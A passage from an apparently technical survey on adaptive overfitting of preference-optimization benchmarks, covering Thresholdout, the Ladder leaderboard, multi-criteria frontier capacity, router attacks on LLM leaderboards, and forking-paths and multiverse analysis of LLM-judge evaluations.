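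The proof makes no assumptions about how the public score is produced, so heavy tuning on the public prompts does not weaken it. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which uses up budget only when the public score is too high. This version suits a benchmark meant mainly to guard against inflated results. Neither version would detect exploitation of the judge.

Comparing raw win rates would waste budget on differences due to chance. With 805 prompts in each set, the difference between the public and hidden scores of a model with a 30% win rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, so about 8% of untuned models would exceed a 4-point threshold by chance. These false alarms would also cluster, because nearly every model scores lower on the hidden prompts if they happen to be harder. The organizers could instead compare each model's lead over a fixed baseline on the two sets,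 which removes most of the chance variation that models share. If the errors of the model and the baseline have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the false alarm rate to about 0.6%.

The formal guarantee applies until $B$ queries have had public scores that are wrong by more than $\tau/2$. Until then, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth. For a small budget, the constants in the theorem require

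$$
n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4k/\beta)}{\tau^2}
$$

With 100 queries, a 5% chance of failure, the smallest possible budget ($B = 1$) and 805 hidden prompts, $\tau$ is 4.14. The theorem therefore guarantees that each reported win rate is within 414 percentage points of the true one, which is uninformative because win rates lie between 0 and 100%.

Thresholdout's proven bound would require 5.5 million hidden prompts to guarantee ±5 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,659 prompts would be enough for 100 queries fixed in advance. Using a new set of 1,659 prompts for each of 100 adaptive queries would take about 166,000. By this comparison, Thresholdout's bound needs fewer prompts than fresh sets only after about 3,000 queries.

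The settings from the simulation do not transfer well either. The simulation used 10,000 held-out items. With only 805 prompts, standard errors are about 3.5 times as large. Scaling the settings to match would raise the threshold to 14 points and the noise to 3.5. The server would then fail to detect most of the inflation that matters when two methods are a few points apart.

### Tighter bounds and less hostile analysts

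Other methods for adaptive data analysis also have weak guarantees. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) found that the published bounds beat using a new part of the data for each query only when both the dataset and the number of queries are large. The paper derived tighter bounds for averages with normally distributed noise. On 805 prompts, at 95% confidence, its formula gives about ±24 points for one query and ±64 for 100. These margins are much narrower than ±414, but still too wide to be useful for a benchmark.

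Proving a much smaller error bound would require assumptions about the analyst, not just better mathematics. In a test with 5,000 data points, Rogers and colleagues designed a hostile query whose actual error was within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even after 50,000 queries.

The main objection to the theory is that its guarantees hold against someone who is trying to overfit, whereas researchers want methods that work and do not submit random guesses. Zrnic and Hardt have proved better bounds for analysts whose choices depend on earlier results only in limited ways. Rogers and colleagues think such limits may explain why overfitting in practice is milder than the worst case, but point out that the bounds apply only if someone can inspect the analyst and verify the assumption. Tests on newly collected data provide more direct evidence of how much ordinary researchers overfit.

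Good intentions do not fully protect a held-out set, however. The simulated analyst who reported 63% on random labels was following a standard procedure for choosing variables, and the team that combined its lucky changes was only trying to improve its recipe. Good intentions offer no protection when a program searches for better scores automatically, and a program can make far more queries than a person.

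Rogers and colleagues therefore propose Guess and Check, a method that requires no assumption about the analyst. Any procedure may supply an estimate and a margin of error. The method compares the estimate with the average on a held-out set and approves it if the two are close enough. Otherwise, it releases a rounded held-out average and checks later estimates more strictly. Margins stay narrow when the analyst rarely overfits, but frequent overfitting soon widens them.

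The proof counts the possible sequences of answers, as in the argument about $806^{100}$ sequences. Every approval is the same answer, so there are few possible sequences when most answers are approvals. In one experiment with 30,000 data points, 4 of 40,000 estimates failed the check, and the approved margins were almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. In tests with smaller datasets, the method began to outperform using fresh data for each query at about 2,000 points.

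The organizers could use public win rates as the guesses and check them against 805 hidden prompts. In the simplest form of the method, at 95% confidence, the held-out average has a margin of error of 5.4 points at the first query and 9.3 at the hundredth, if every earlier check has succeeded. One earlier failure would widen the margin at the hundredth query to roughly 12 points. The approved margin must also cover the difference between the public and hidden scores. If the hundredth model wins 40% of comparisons on the public prompts and 38% on the hidden ones, the organizers could certify its public win rate to within 11.3 points, which is the 9.3-point margin plus the 2-point difference.

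That is enough to detect a badly inflated score, but not to confirm SimPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Reducing the held-out margin at the hundredth query to 2 points would take about 17,000 hidden prompts, and the judge would have to score every submitted model on all of them.

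## Leaderboards that report only improvements, with one criterion and with several

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know how good the best method is, not the exact scores of failed attempts. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that an organizer who tracks only the best score so far needs far less data than one who must answer every query accurately, as Thresholdout does.

They call the quantity to keep small the leaderboard error. In terms of win rates, let $B_t$ be the highest true win rate among the first $t$ configurations, and let $R_t$ be the figure that the leaderboard shows after submission $t$. Over $k$ submissions,

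$$
\text{leaderboard error} = \max_{t \le k}\,\lvert R_t - B_t\rvert, \qquad B_t = \max_{i \le t} W_D^J(c_i)
$$

This error can be small even if the leaderboard reveals almost nothing about the configurations that were not improvements, and withholding their scores protects the held-out set.

### The Ladder algorithm

The Ladder has one setting, a step size $\eta$. The organizers keep the verdicts hidden and process each submission as follows:

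1. Compute its win rate on the held-out prompts.
2. If that win rate beats the figure on the leaderboard by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and show it as the new figure.
3. Otherwise, leave the old figure in place.

The table follows five invented submissions with a step size of 2 points.

| Submission | Win rate on held-out prompts | Win rate to beat | Leaderboard shows |
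|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | None | 30% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 32% | 34% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 36% | 34% |

The team learns that submissions 2, 4 and 5 were not clear improvements. The leaderboard hides that submission 5 beat submission 3 by 1.4 points and that submission 4 trailed submission 3 by 1.2, but differences of that size are mostly luck. However, the leaderboard now understates the best score by 1.7 points.

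The proof relies on counting the histories the team could have seen. The history above can be fully described by saying that the figure was 30% from the first submission and 34% from the third. With a 2-point step, the figure can take only 51 values and never falls, so 100 submissions can produce about $2\times10^{40}$ different histories. If the leaderboard showed every exact score on 805 prompts, there would be more than $10^{290}$. Each history determines the next configuration, so with fewer histories, Hoeffding's inequality has to cover fewer configurations.

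A smaller step makes the figure more precise but allows more updates, and therefore more histories. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is roughly $\sqrt{\log(kn)/(\eta n)}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ prompts. Setting it equal to the step size gives the best balance and the bound that Blum and Hardt prove:

$$
\text{leaderboard error} \le O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)
$$

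For 100 submissions on 805 prompts, the expression inside the $O(\cdot)$ is about 0.24, or 24 points. With the constants in Blum and Hardt's theorem included, the guarantee at 95% confidence is about 35 points, using a step of 11 points. Counting the histories exactly instead of using the theorem's estimate reduces this to about 24 points, with a step of 5. The same counting argument gave about 65 points for a benchmark that shows every score.

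An error bound of 24 points is too wide for preference optimization, where published methods often differ by 2 or 3 points. If the leaderboard shows 40%, the bound guarantees only that the best true win rate is between 16% and 64%. Shrinking the bound to 2 points would take about 2.4 million prompts. Its strength is that it hardly depends on the number of submissions, since 10,000 of them would raise it only from 24 points to 27.

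Blum and Hardt prove that, even if the submissions are fixed in advance, no method can push the worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, which is about 7.6 points here, ignoring constants. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, came closer to this bound with a randomized version whose error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

### The Ladder in practice

A fixed step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item and updates the reported score if the lead exceeds one standard error of the difference. On AlpacaEval 2, one standard error would be about 1 point for two configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. This rule is a heuristic that the error bound does not cover, and chance alone would produce such a lead about 16% of the time.

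They tested this version on 4,000 hidden labels against the majority-vote attack, in which an attacker combines the random guesses that happened to score well. On a leaderboard that showed every score to five decimal places, the attacker's score became badly inflated as submissions accumulated. Under the Ladder, the attacker could combine only the guesses that had set new records, and the inflation stayed close to what the single best guess would gain by luck. Even with no minimum step, 100 equally good random guesses set only about five records on average.

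Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, through the Ladder. Its rankings were almost the same as the official ones, with only a few swaps in the top ten, so withholding scores did little harm to the rankings. The replay provides little evidence about whether the Ladder protects against overfitting, because hardly any had occurred in that competition.

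The Ladder still leaks information each time it shows a new record. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits those records and proposes showing an estimate from a random resample of the held-out data instead of the actual score. Multiple accounts are another weakness if every team has its own Ladder, because a person who opens ten accounts gets ten sets of answers about the same held-out items. The amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

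### Researchers as an informal Ladder

No major preference benchmark runs a Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may behave as if one were in place. Researchers who use a held-out set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best learn no more than they would from a Ladder. This could explain why heavily reused test sets sometimes remain reliable.

In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht restate the idea as the "leaderboard principle" and add a cause. Journals and conferences favor state-of-the-art results, so researchers publish a model only if it clearly improves on earlier ones. Hardt and Recht do not claim that this fully explains the lack of overfitting, and they also discuss model similarity, which Mania, Miller and colleagues studied in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). If a better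 model is right on nearly every example that a weaker one gets right, the models make similar mistakes, and repeated testing reveals less about the test set than the worst case assumes.

The argument needs four things to be true, and each is doubtful for preference optimization.

Researchers must react only to clear improvements, but in practice a team that tunes $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2 sees the exact win rate of every run. The team might try a nearby value after a run half a point below the best, and a more distant value after a run 10 points below, whereas a Ladder would have returned the same result for both runs.

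Failed attempts must also not influence later ones. Many failures go unpublished, so other teams don't see them, but the team that ran them knows the results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers often have full access to the test set and take ideas from papers that presumably report only the best of many models. Each such paper may therefore look like one step on a Ladder but come from a private search with complete feedback.

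A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so if researchers counted only gains of at least 5 points, there could be at most about 20 improvements on one benchmark. Preference optimization papers often present smaller gains as progress, such as SimPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even a strict threshold would not remove the winner's curse.

Finally, everyone must agree on what counts as best. ImageNet researchers largely did, because accuracy was the main result. Language models have many scores, and the order of the leaders can depend on how someone combines them. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top contenders. Hardt concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet period do not extend to such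 benchmarks.

### Frontier capacity

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder's protection can fail when there are several criteria. In their set-up, each submission has a profile, a list of its losses on $d$ criteria, each from 0 to 1. A user may request any weighting of the criteria, meaning any set of non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the leaderboard still reports only the best value so far under that weighting.

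Their example has two criteria and three submissions.

| Submission | Loss on criterion 1 | Loss on criterion 2 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $b_2$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $b_3$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On the equally weighted average, $b_2$ improves on $b_1$ by 0.1 and $b_3$ is no improvement, so a Ladder that used only this average would reveal nothing about $b_3$. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, $b_3$ beats the previous best by 0.3. Each of the three submissions is the best so far for some user when it arrives, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about all three.

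Frontier capacity measures how long this can continue. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each new one beats every earlier one by at least a margin $\gamma$ under some allowed weighting. In symbols, every $b_t$ after the first must have a weighting $w_t$ such that

$$
\langle w_t, b_s\rangle - \langle w_t, b_t\rangle \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } s < t
$$

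where $\langle w, b\rangle$ is the weighted average of the losses in $b$. The three profiles above form such a sequence for $\gamma = 0.1$.

With one fixed weighting, the capacity at that margin is 11, because a loss can fall by 0.1 at most ten times. If users may look at any single criterion but not mix them, the capacity is $1 + 10d$ for $d$ criteria, or 51 for five. If they may mix criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with $d$. Allouah and Duchi constructed 4,096 profiles on 36 criteria for a simulation, each clearly the best under its own weighting.

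### From log k to √k

With a long sequence of this kind, an analyst can get answers to arbitrary queries from a leaderboard that reports only the best value. The analyst takes profiles that will each be best under a known weighting and shifts each one slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to a query about the hidden data. The shift is too small to change which submission is best, so the leaderboard must report the newest submission's value, and the analyst can work out the answer from it. The analyst can then use all the earlier answers to choose the next query, which is the situation the Ladder was meant to avoid.

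For a fixed accuracy and confidence, and with users free to choose any weighting, the necessary number of test items $n$ grows with the number of submissions $k$ as follows:

$$
n \text{ is of order } \begin{cases} \log k & \text{for any fixed number of criteria } d \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{when } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k \end{cases}
$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten. Answering $k$ general adaptive queries requires a held-out set whose size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, so once a leaderboard's required size grows at that rate too, tracking only the best submission no longer slows the growth. Between the two rates, the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Because $\log k$ is small (about 9 for 10,000 submissions), the advantage could disappear with a modest number of criteria, but the proof does not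 give the constant needed to calculate that number.

The $\sqrt{k}$ scaling remains if either the users fix all their weightings in advance or the leaderboard names an approximate winner without giving any score. Limiting users to one criterion at a time does help, because the number of criteria would then have to be of order $k$, not $\log k$, to produce $\sqrt{k}$ scaling.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder stores a set of noisy profiles and adds a new one only if it improves on the stored set by a margin under some allowed weighting. Checking only the weighting a user has just requested could discard profiles that are needed later. Suppose lower values are better, the stored profile is $(0, 1)$, and a submission with profile $(1, 0)$ arrives while the user is asking about criterion 1. The submission does not improve on criterion 1, so this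 check would reject it, even though it is the best possible answer for criterion 2.

Frontier capacity limits the number of updates, and the test set has to grow roughly with the square root of that limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d/2+2)}$ items for an error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ criteria. Halving the error takes about 6 times as many items with one criterion and 23 times as many with five.

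### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

These theorems describe the worst case. To test for the weakness on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived scores from four multi-task benchmarks. They chose two strong models with complementary errors and built thousands of random routers, each sending some prompts to one model and the rest to the other. They could score a router from the stored results without running any model. After submitting all the routers, they built a final one by majority vote among those that had received favorable feedback. As in the attack on a single score, only this last submission depended on earlier results.

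Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of restricted feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's average score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. They randomly divided the test items into a reused half-hidden set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set, and ran 250 trials with different divisions.

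| Benchmark | Criteria | Submissions | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 32,768 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 2,048 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 32,768 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 32,768 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
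| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The gap is the largest difference, at any point in a trial, between the best score published from the reused items and the best score on the held-out items. The table gives its 90th percentile across trials, so a typical trial had a smaller gap. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial.

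The difference comes from how much information each kind of feedback releases. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback released the profiles of almost 13,000 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback released a new record in fewer than one trial in a hundred. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback released an average of about 1,018 profiles per trial, and scalar feedback released an average of about two records.

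Scalar feedback also produced many false winners on three of the benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about the informal Ladder. There was no minimum step, so even the smallest new record counted. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with scalar feedback but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but risked hiding real improvements.

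First place was also fairly easy to reach, because the attacks started from models already ranked between first and seventh, and a gain of a few points by luck could put a router in the lead. On HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank under Pareto feedback was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones, close to the ranks of its two component models.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this weakness. Developers do not submit thousands of random routers and take a majority vote. Settling the question would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains persisted on fresh data.

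### Several scores in one preference optimization paper

Preference optimization methods can be ranked in many ways, since some papers report tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety alongside judge-based scores from several benchmarks. A method can rank first under some weighting of these scores without ranking first on most of them. In the experiments of Feuer and colleagues, for example, applying DPO to a model trained with UltraChat raised its Arena-Hard score by 4.6 points and lowered its world-knowledge score by 1.8. If only those two scores count, the DPO model ranks above the original only if Arena-Hard has more than 28% of the weight.

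Scoring a method on more criteria makes it more likely to appear improved by chance, even without adaptive search. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline on every criterion, and its developers treat a lead of one standard error as an improvement. With one criterion, chance produces such a lead 16% of the time. With four independent criteria, it produces at least one such lead 50% of the time, and with eight, 75%. If the developers keep the change because of such a lead and build on it, they are basing the next design on a chance result.

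Real criteria are not independent. Raw and length-controlled win rates come from the same verdicts on the same prompts, so together they give much less than two separate chances to be best. In the Qwen3 experiments of Mahadik and colleagues, chat benchmarks agreed with one another far more than benchmarks without a judge did. Adding safety and knowledge tests to a paper therefore probably creates more ways to be best than adding another chat benchmark. Those tests are still worth running because a win rate alone can hide a loss of safety, but a lead on one of them is weaker evidence if the developers were tracking them all.

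The attack budgets were also much larger than those of a typical search. The grids of Meng and colleagues allow 244 configurations for each starting model, about an eighth of the smallest budget and less than a hundredth of the largest. But preference optimization researchers get far more feedback than the attackers did. They see every score of every configuration, whether or not it sets a record, and the judge's verdict on each prompt. Many teams also share the same benchmarks. The experiments therefore don't directly estimate the adaptivity gap in this field, but they weaken the case for assuming it is small because researchers care only about clear improvements.

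Authors can also choose which scores to emphasize after seeing them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. *Position* (Oh, 2026) argues that claims of state-of-the-art performance should be no stronger than the evidence for them, and finds that such claims can be fragile even on benchmarks with many tasks. A paper whose method leads on Arena-Hard but trails on safety could follow this advice by claiming only the Arena-Hard lead.

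Fixing one weighting before tuning begins would restore the easier problem of a single leaderboard score, however many criteria that score combines. The Ladder's logarithmic growth would then apply if developers received feedback only on the combined score. But a developer who cares mostly about safety may need a different weighting from one who cares mostly about helpfulness, and the benchmark would no longer guarantee comparisons under any weighting except the fixed one.

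## The garden of forking paths in judge-based evaluation

A team that fixes one weighting for its scores still has to choose a judge, word the judge's instructions and decide how to handle unfinished answers. Making these choices after looking at the data can bias the result, even if the team runs only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) made this argument about psychology in *The garden of forking paths*.

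### One analysis among many possible ones

Psychologists usually support a claim with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. That probability depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken compare four procedures. In the table, $y$ is the data, $\phi$ stands for choices such as which participants to exclude, and $T$ is the outcome of the test.

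| What the researchers do | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Run the only test available | $T(y)$ |
| Choose a test before seeing the data | $T(y;\phi)$ |
| Choose a test in light of the data and run only that one | $T(y;\phi(y))$ |
| Run many tests and report the best | $T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$ |

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers often choose a single test based on the data and then defend it as if they had chosen it beforehand. They see no reason to think that researchers regularly run many tests and report the best, which is what people usually mean by p-hacking or fishing.

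Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats do better on mathematics problems about health care and Republicans on problems about the military. The researcher could explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the researcher runs a single test that fits the theory, so the choice of test "seems predetermined". But a publishable result could have arisen by chance in several ways, and the p-value accounts for only one of them.

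In a hyperparameter search, the team runs the alternatives, so it can count them and use that number to estimate how much the best configuration's score overstates its true performance. With forking paths, the alternatives are choices the team would have made if the data had looked different, so the team can't count them from a log. The same reasoning applies to adaptive queries, where a valid error bound has to cover every configuration the team might have ended up with.

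### Forks in a preference optimization study

An evaluation with an LLM judge has at least eight such forks. The last column of the table gives an observation that could lead an honest team to prefer one option.

| Choice | Defensible options | Observation that could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The benchmark's usual judge or a newer one | The usual judge seems to misread some answers |
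| Judge prompt | Reasoning first or verdict only | Many verdicts are in the wrong format |
| Answer order | Random order or both orders averaged | The judge seems to favor the first answer |
| Decoding temperature | One for all models or the best for each | One model repeats itself at the shared temperature |
| Baseline | The original model or a stronger one | Nearly every model beats the original |
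| Checkpoint | The last one or the one with the lowest validation loss | The last one writes rambling answers |
| Benchmark version | Arena-Hard v0.1 or v2.0 | Scores on one version are too close together |
| Main results table | All benchmarks or the most informative ones | One benchmark fails to separate the methods |

Even a benchmark's official instructions can leave the choice of judge open. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the standard judge for version 2.0 and GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

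Changing a method in response to the data is often good practice. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the scoring program could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so Ayyagari required a structured format for the main study. A preference optimization team could reasonably do the same, but its judge set-up would then depend on the first verdicts, since it would have kept the original set-up if they had been readable.

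Small changes to the judge's instructions can also affect verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded the prompt for two OpenAI judges without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. This test covered only ten questions, with responses of similar quality.

### Two honest teams and two winners

Suppose two teams receive the same responses and verdicts for DPO and a new method on AlpacaEval 2. On 45 of the 805 prompts, or 5.6%, the new method's answer reached the length limit and stopped mid-sentence. Each team wrote its own rule for this in advance. Team A drops the affected prompts if they exceed 5% of the total, because the limit caused the bad answers. Team B drops them only if they exceed 10%, because users would also dislike a model that runs on too long.

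The new method beat the benchmark's baseline on 5 of those 45 prompts, and DPO beat it on 20.

| | Prompts kept | New method | DPO | Reported winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 760 | 317 wins (41.7%) | 310 wins (40.8%) | New method, by 0.9 points |
| Team B | 805 | 322 wins (40.0%) | 330 wins (41.0%) | DPO, by 1.0 point |

Neither team cheated or tried a second analysis. If the new method had left only 38 answers unfinished, both teams would have kept every prompt. *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (Rubin, 2017) describes a similar rule in psychology, where a researcher drops a questionnaire item depending on how it affects reliability in the current sample.

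The teams' rules do not depend on which method is ahead, so they do not systematically favor either one. Bias arises when the choice follows the result. Suppose a team makes AlpacaEval 2 its main result if its method leads there, and otherwise turns to Arena-Hard on the grounds that harder prompts are a better test. If the two methods are equally good, the probability that the main result shows the new one ahead is

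$$
\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arccos r}{2\pi}
$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the chance errors of the two leads. With independent errors, the new method appears ahead 75% of the time instead of 50%. If both leads have the same standard error, the average reported lead is 0.4 standard errors. When the method leads on AlpacaEval 2 at once, the team runs only one analysis and has no failed attempt to disclose, but its result still comes from a procedure that favors the new method.

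Switching to a second judge on the same prompts would have a smaller effect. If $r$ is 0.8, the new method would appear ahead 60% of the time, with an average lead of only 0.08 standard errors. One such choice does little harm, but a team may make several. With a third independent benchmark to fall back on, the chance of appearing ahead would rise from 75% to 88%.

### How far a change of judge moves results

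Yorke measured the effect of the choice of judge instructions while holding the responses fixed. The October 2026 study used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini, a pair whose published result was close to 50%. GPT-4.1 judged the responses under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of two sets of criteria, two output formats, and whether a sentence described the task as coding assistance.

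Yorke ran every set-up at least twice at temperature zero, which should make a model's output most repeatable. The judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, tie or loss on that prompt. The table compares three of the changes with the default set-up. The last column subtracts the average rate at which outcomes changed when Yorke reran the two set-ups unchanged, to separate the effect of new instructions from ordinary inconsistency.

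| Change to the default judge | Change in score, in points | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | About 1 | 21.2% | |
| Coding description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy put first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 |

Putting accuracy first barely changed the score but altered more outcomes than rerunning did. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar but larger effect, changing 38.3% of outcomes while moving the score by only 0.2 points. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points.

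Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning mainly increased ties, from 18.5% of prompts to 43.5%. The instructions for this set-up also left out writing a reference answer and checking for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause. The judge was more consistent on reruns without reasoning, but Yorke had almost no correct answers to compare with, so could not tell which set-up was more accurate.

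Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten judge models on tasks where the judge assesses one text at a time, which is closer to MT-Bench's grades than to a win rate. When the judges rated the toxicity of sentences, changing only the numerical scale moved the average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. Most of the effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges treated zero as "neutral". Without that scale, the average difference was 0.07 points.

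The same judges also marked answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in front of them. Every design was between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but the designs made different kinds of mistakes. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with a detailed one. The choice of judge model mattered most overall, but no model was consistently best. Six models ranked first for agreement with people on toxicity in at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale.

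Ayyagari's results show how such differences affect rankings on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, which are common benchmarks in preference optimization. Four judges assessed ten models, with ten reruns each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same leading models every time, but it disagreed with two Claude Sonnet judges about the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs in which one model was expected to be better, mostly because it was newer, larger or higher on public leaderboards. The expected order held in every Gemini rerun for 12 pairs, but it held across all the judges that assessed a pair for only 8.

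### Large and small gaps

Many verdicts can change without moving the score much because changes in opposite directions cancel. Between the first two runs of Yorke's default set-up, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. If the direction of each change is random, 105 changes typically leave an imbalance of about $\sqrt{105} \approx 10$ prompts. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and each of those counts for at most half a win, so an imbalance of 10 moves the score on 496 prompts by about 1 point.

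This stability weakens the forking-paths critique for large gains. Gelman and Loken themselves accept that data-dependent choices matter less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. SimPO's 8.3-point lead over DPO on the Mistral-7B base model is twice the largest shift Yorke measured, so SimPO would probably still lead even if a shift of that size affected only one of the two methods.

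A lead of one or two points is much less secure. Changing the judge usually moves both methods' scores in the same direction, so part of the shift cancels, but a difference of a point or two could easily remain. In Yorke's study, where 50 means the models are equal, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9 against o3-mini in the four set-ups with reasoning but 49.4 to 49.9 in the four without, which put o3-mini slightly ahead. Small shifts also matter on a crowded leaderboard. Three identical runs of the default set-up ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

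A model trained to fit one judge's preferences may lose even a large lead under another judge. In the *LSC-DPO* experiments, the released DPO and SimPO models fell from well above their SFT starting point to below it when a newer judge scored them, though the new evaluation may have differed in other ways too. Yorke's scores were stable, but they came from two general-purpose commercial models, so they are weak evidence about models tuned toward a particular judge.

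### Multiverse analysis

One remedy is to report the results of every defensible analysis. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing transparency*, call this a multiverse analysis. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, discard inconsistent combinations, and run the rest.

Steegen et al. applied the method to a published study of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on their relationship status. Five choices about preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, gave 120 consistent paths for the first sample and 210 for the second. The original study had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity in both samples. Steegen et al. found one in only 7 of the 120 paths for the first sample and in 88 of the 210 for the second.

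The full set of results also shows which choices matter. In the second sample, the results depended heavily on whether women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, while the rules for excluding participants made little difference. A clearer survey question would have removed the ambiguity. Preregistration would have stopped the researchers from choosing an analysis based on its results, but it would still have shown only one of the possible analyses.

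Yorke's comparison of eight set-ups is a small multiverse analysis. Which model comes out ahead depends on whether the judge reasons before giving a verdict, and hardly at all on the criteria or the task description. The benchmark's organizers could therefore remove the most important ambiguity by requiring one output format.

A paper comparing a new method with DPO on AlpacaEval 2 could report results for every combination of three judges, two judge prompts, two baselines, and raw or length-controlled scoring, which makes 24 paths. Raw and length-controlled scores use the same verdicts, so the team would need 12 sets of verdicts per method, or 19,320 judgments in all, and no further training. Readers would then learn whether the new method led on 23 of the 24 paths or only 13. Varying the decoding temperature as well would require new responses.

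All 24 paths would use the same prompts, however, so agreement among them could not rule out adaptive overfitting.

Someone also has to decide which paths are reasonable. Steegen et al. accept that this is subjective. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that authors can still add or omit paths selectively, and proposes asking many people to contribute to the list. Evidence can sometimes narrow the choice. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed the scoring criteria and reference answer from GPT-4o's instructions, and its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.49. A team with a better judge prompt available would have good reason to leave out one that bare. But researchers often have no strong theoretical reason for their choices, as Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis.

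### Public benchmarks and the comparison with psychology

A machine learning researcher might object that the comparison with psychology is unfair, because benchmarks are public, many teams release their models, and another group can rerun an evaluation without recruiting participants. This is a real advantage. The *LSC-DPO* experiments could test the SimPO models with a new judge only because Meng and colleagues had released those models.

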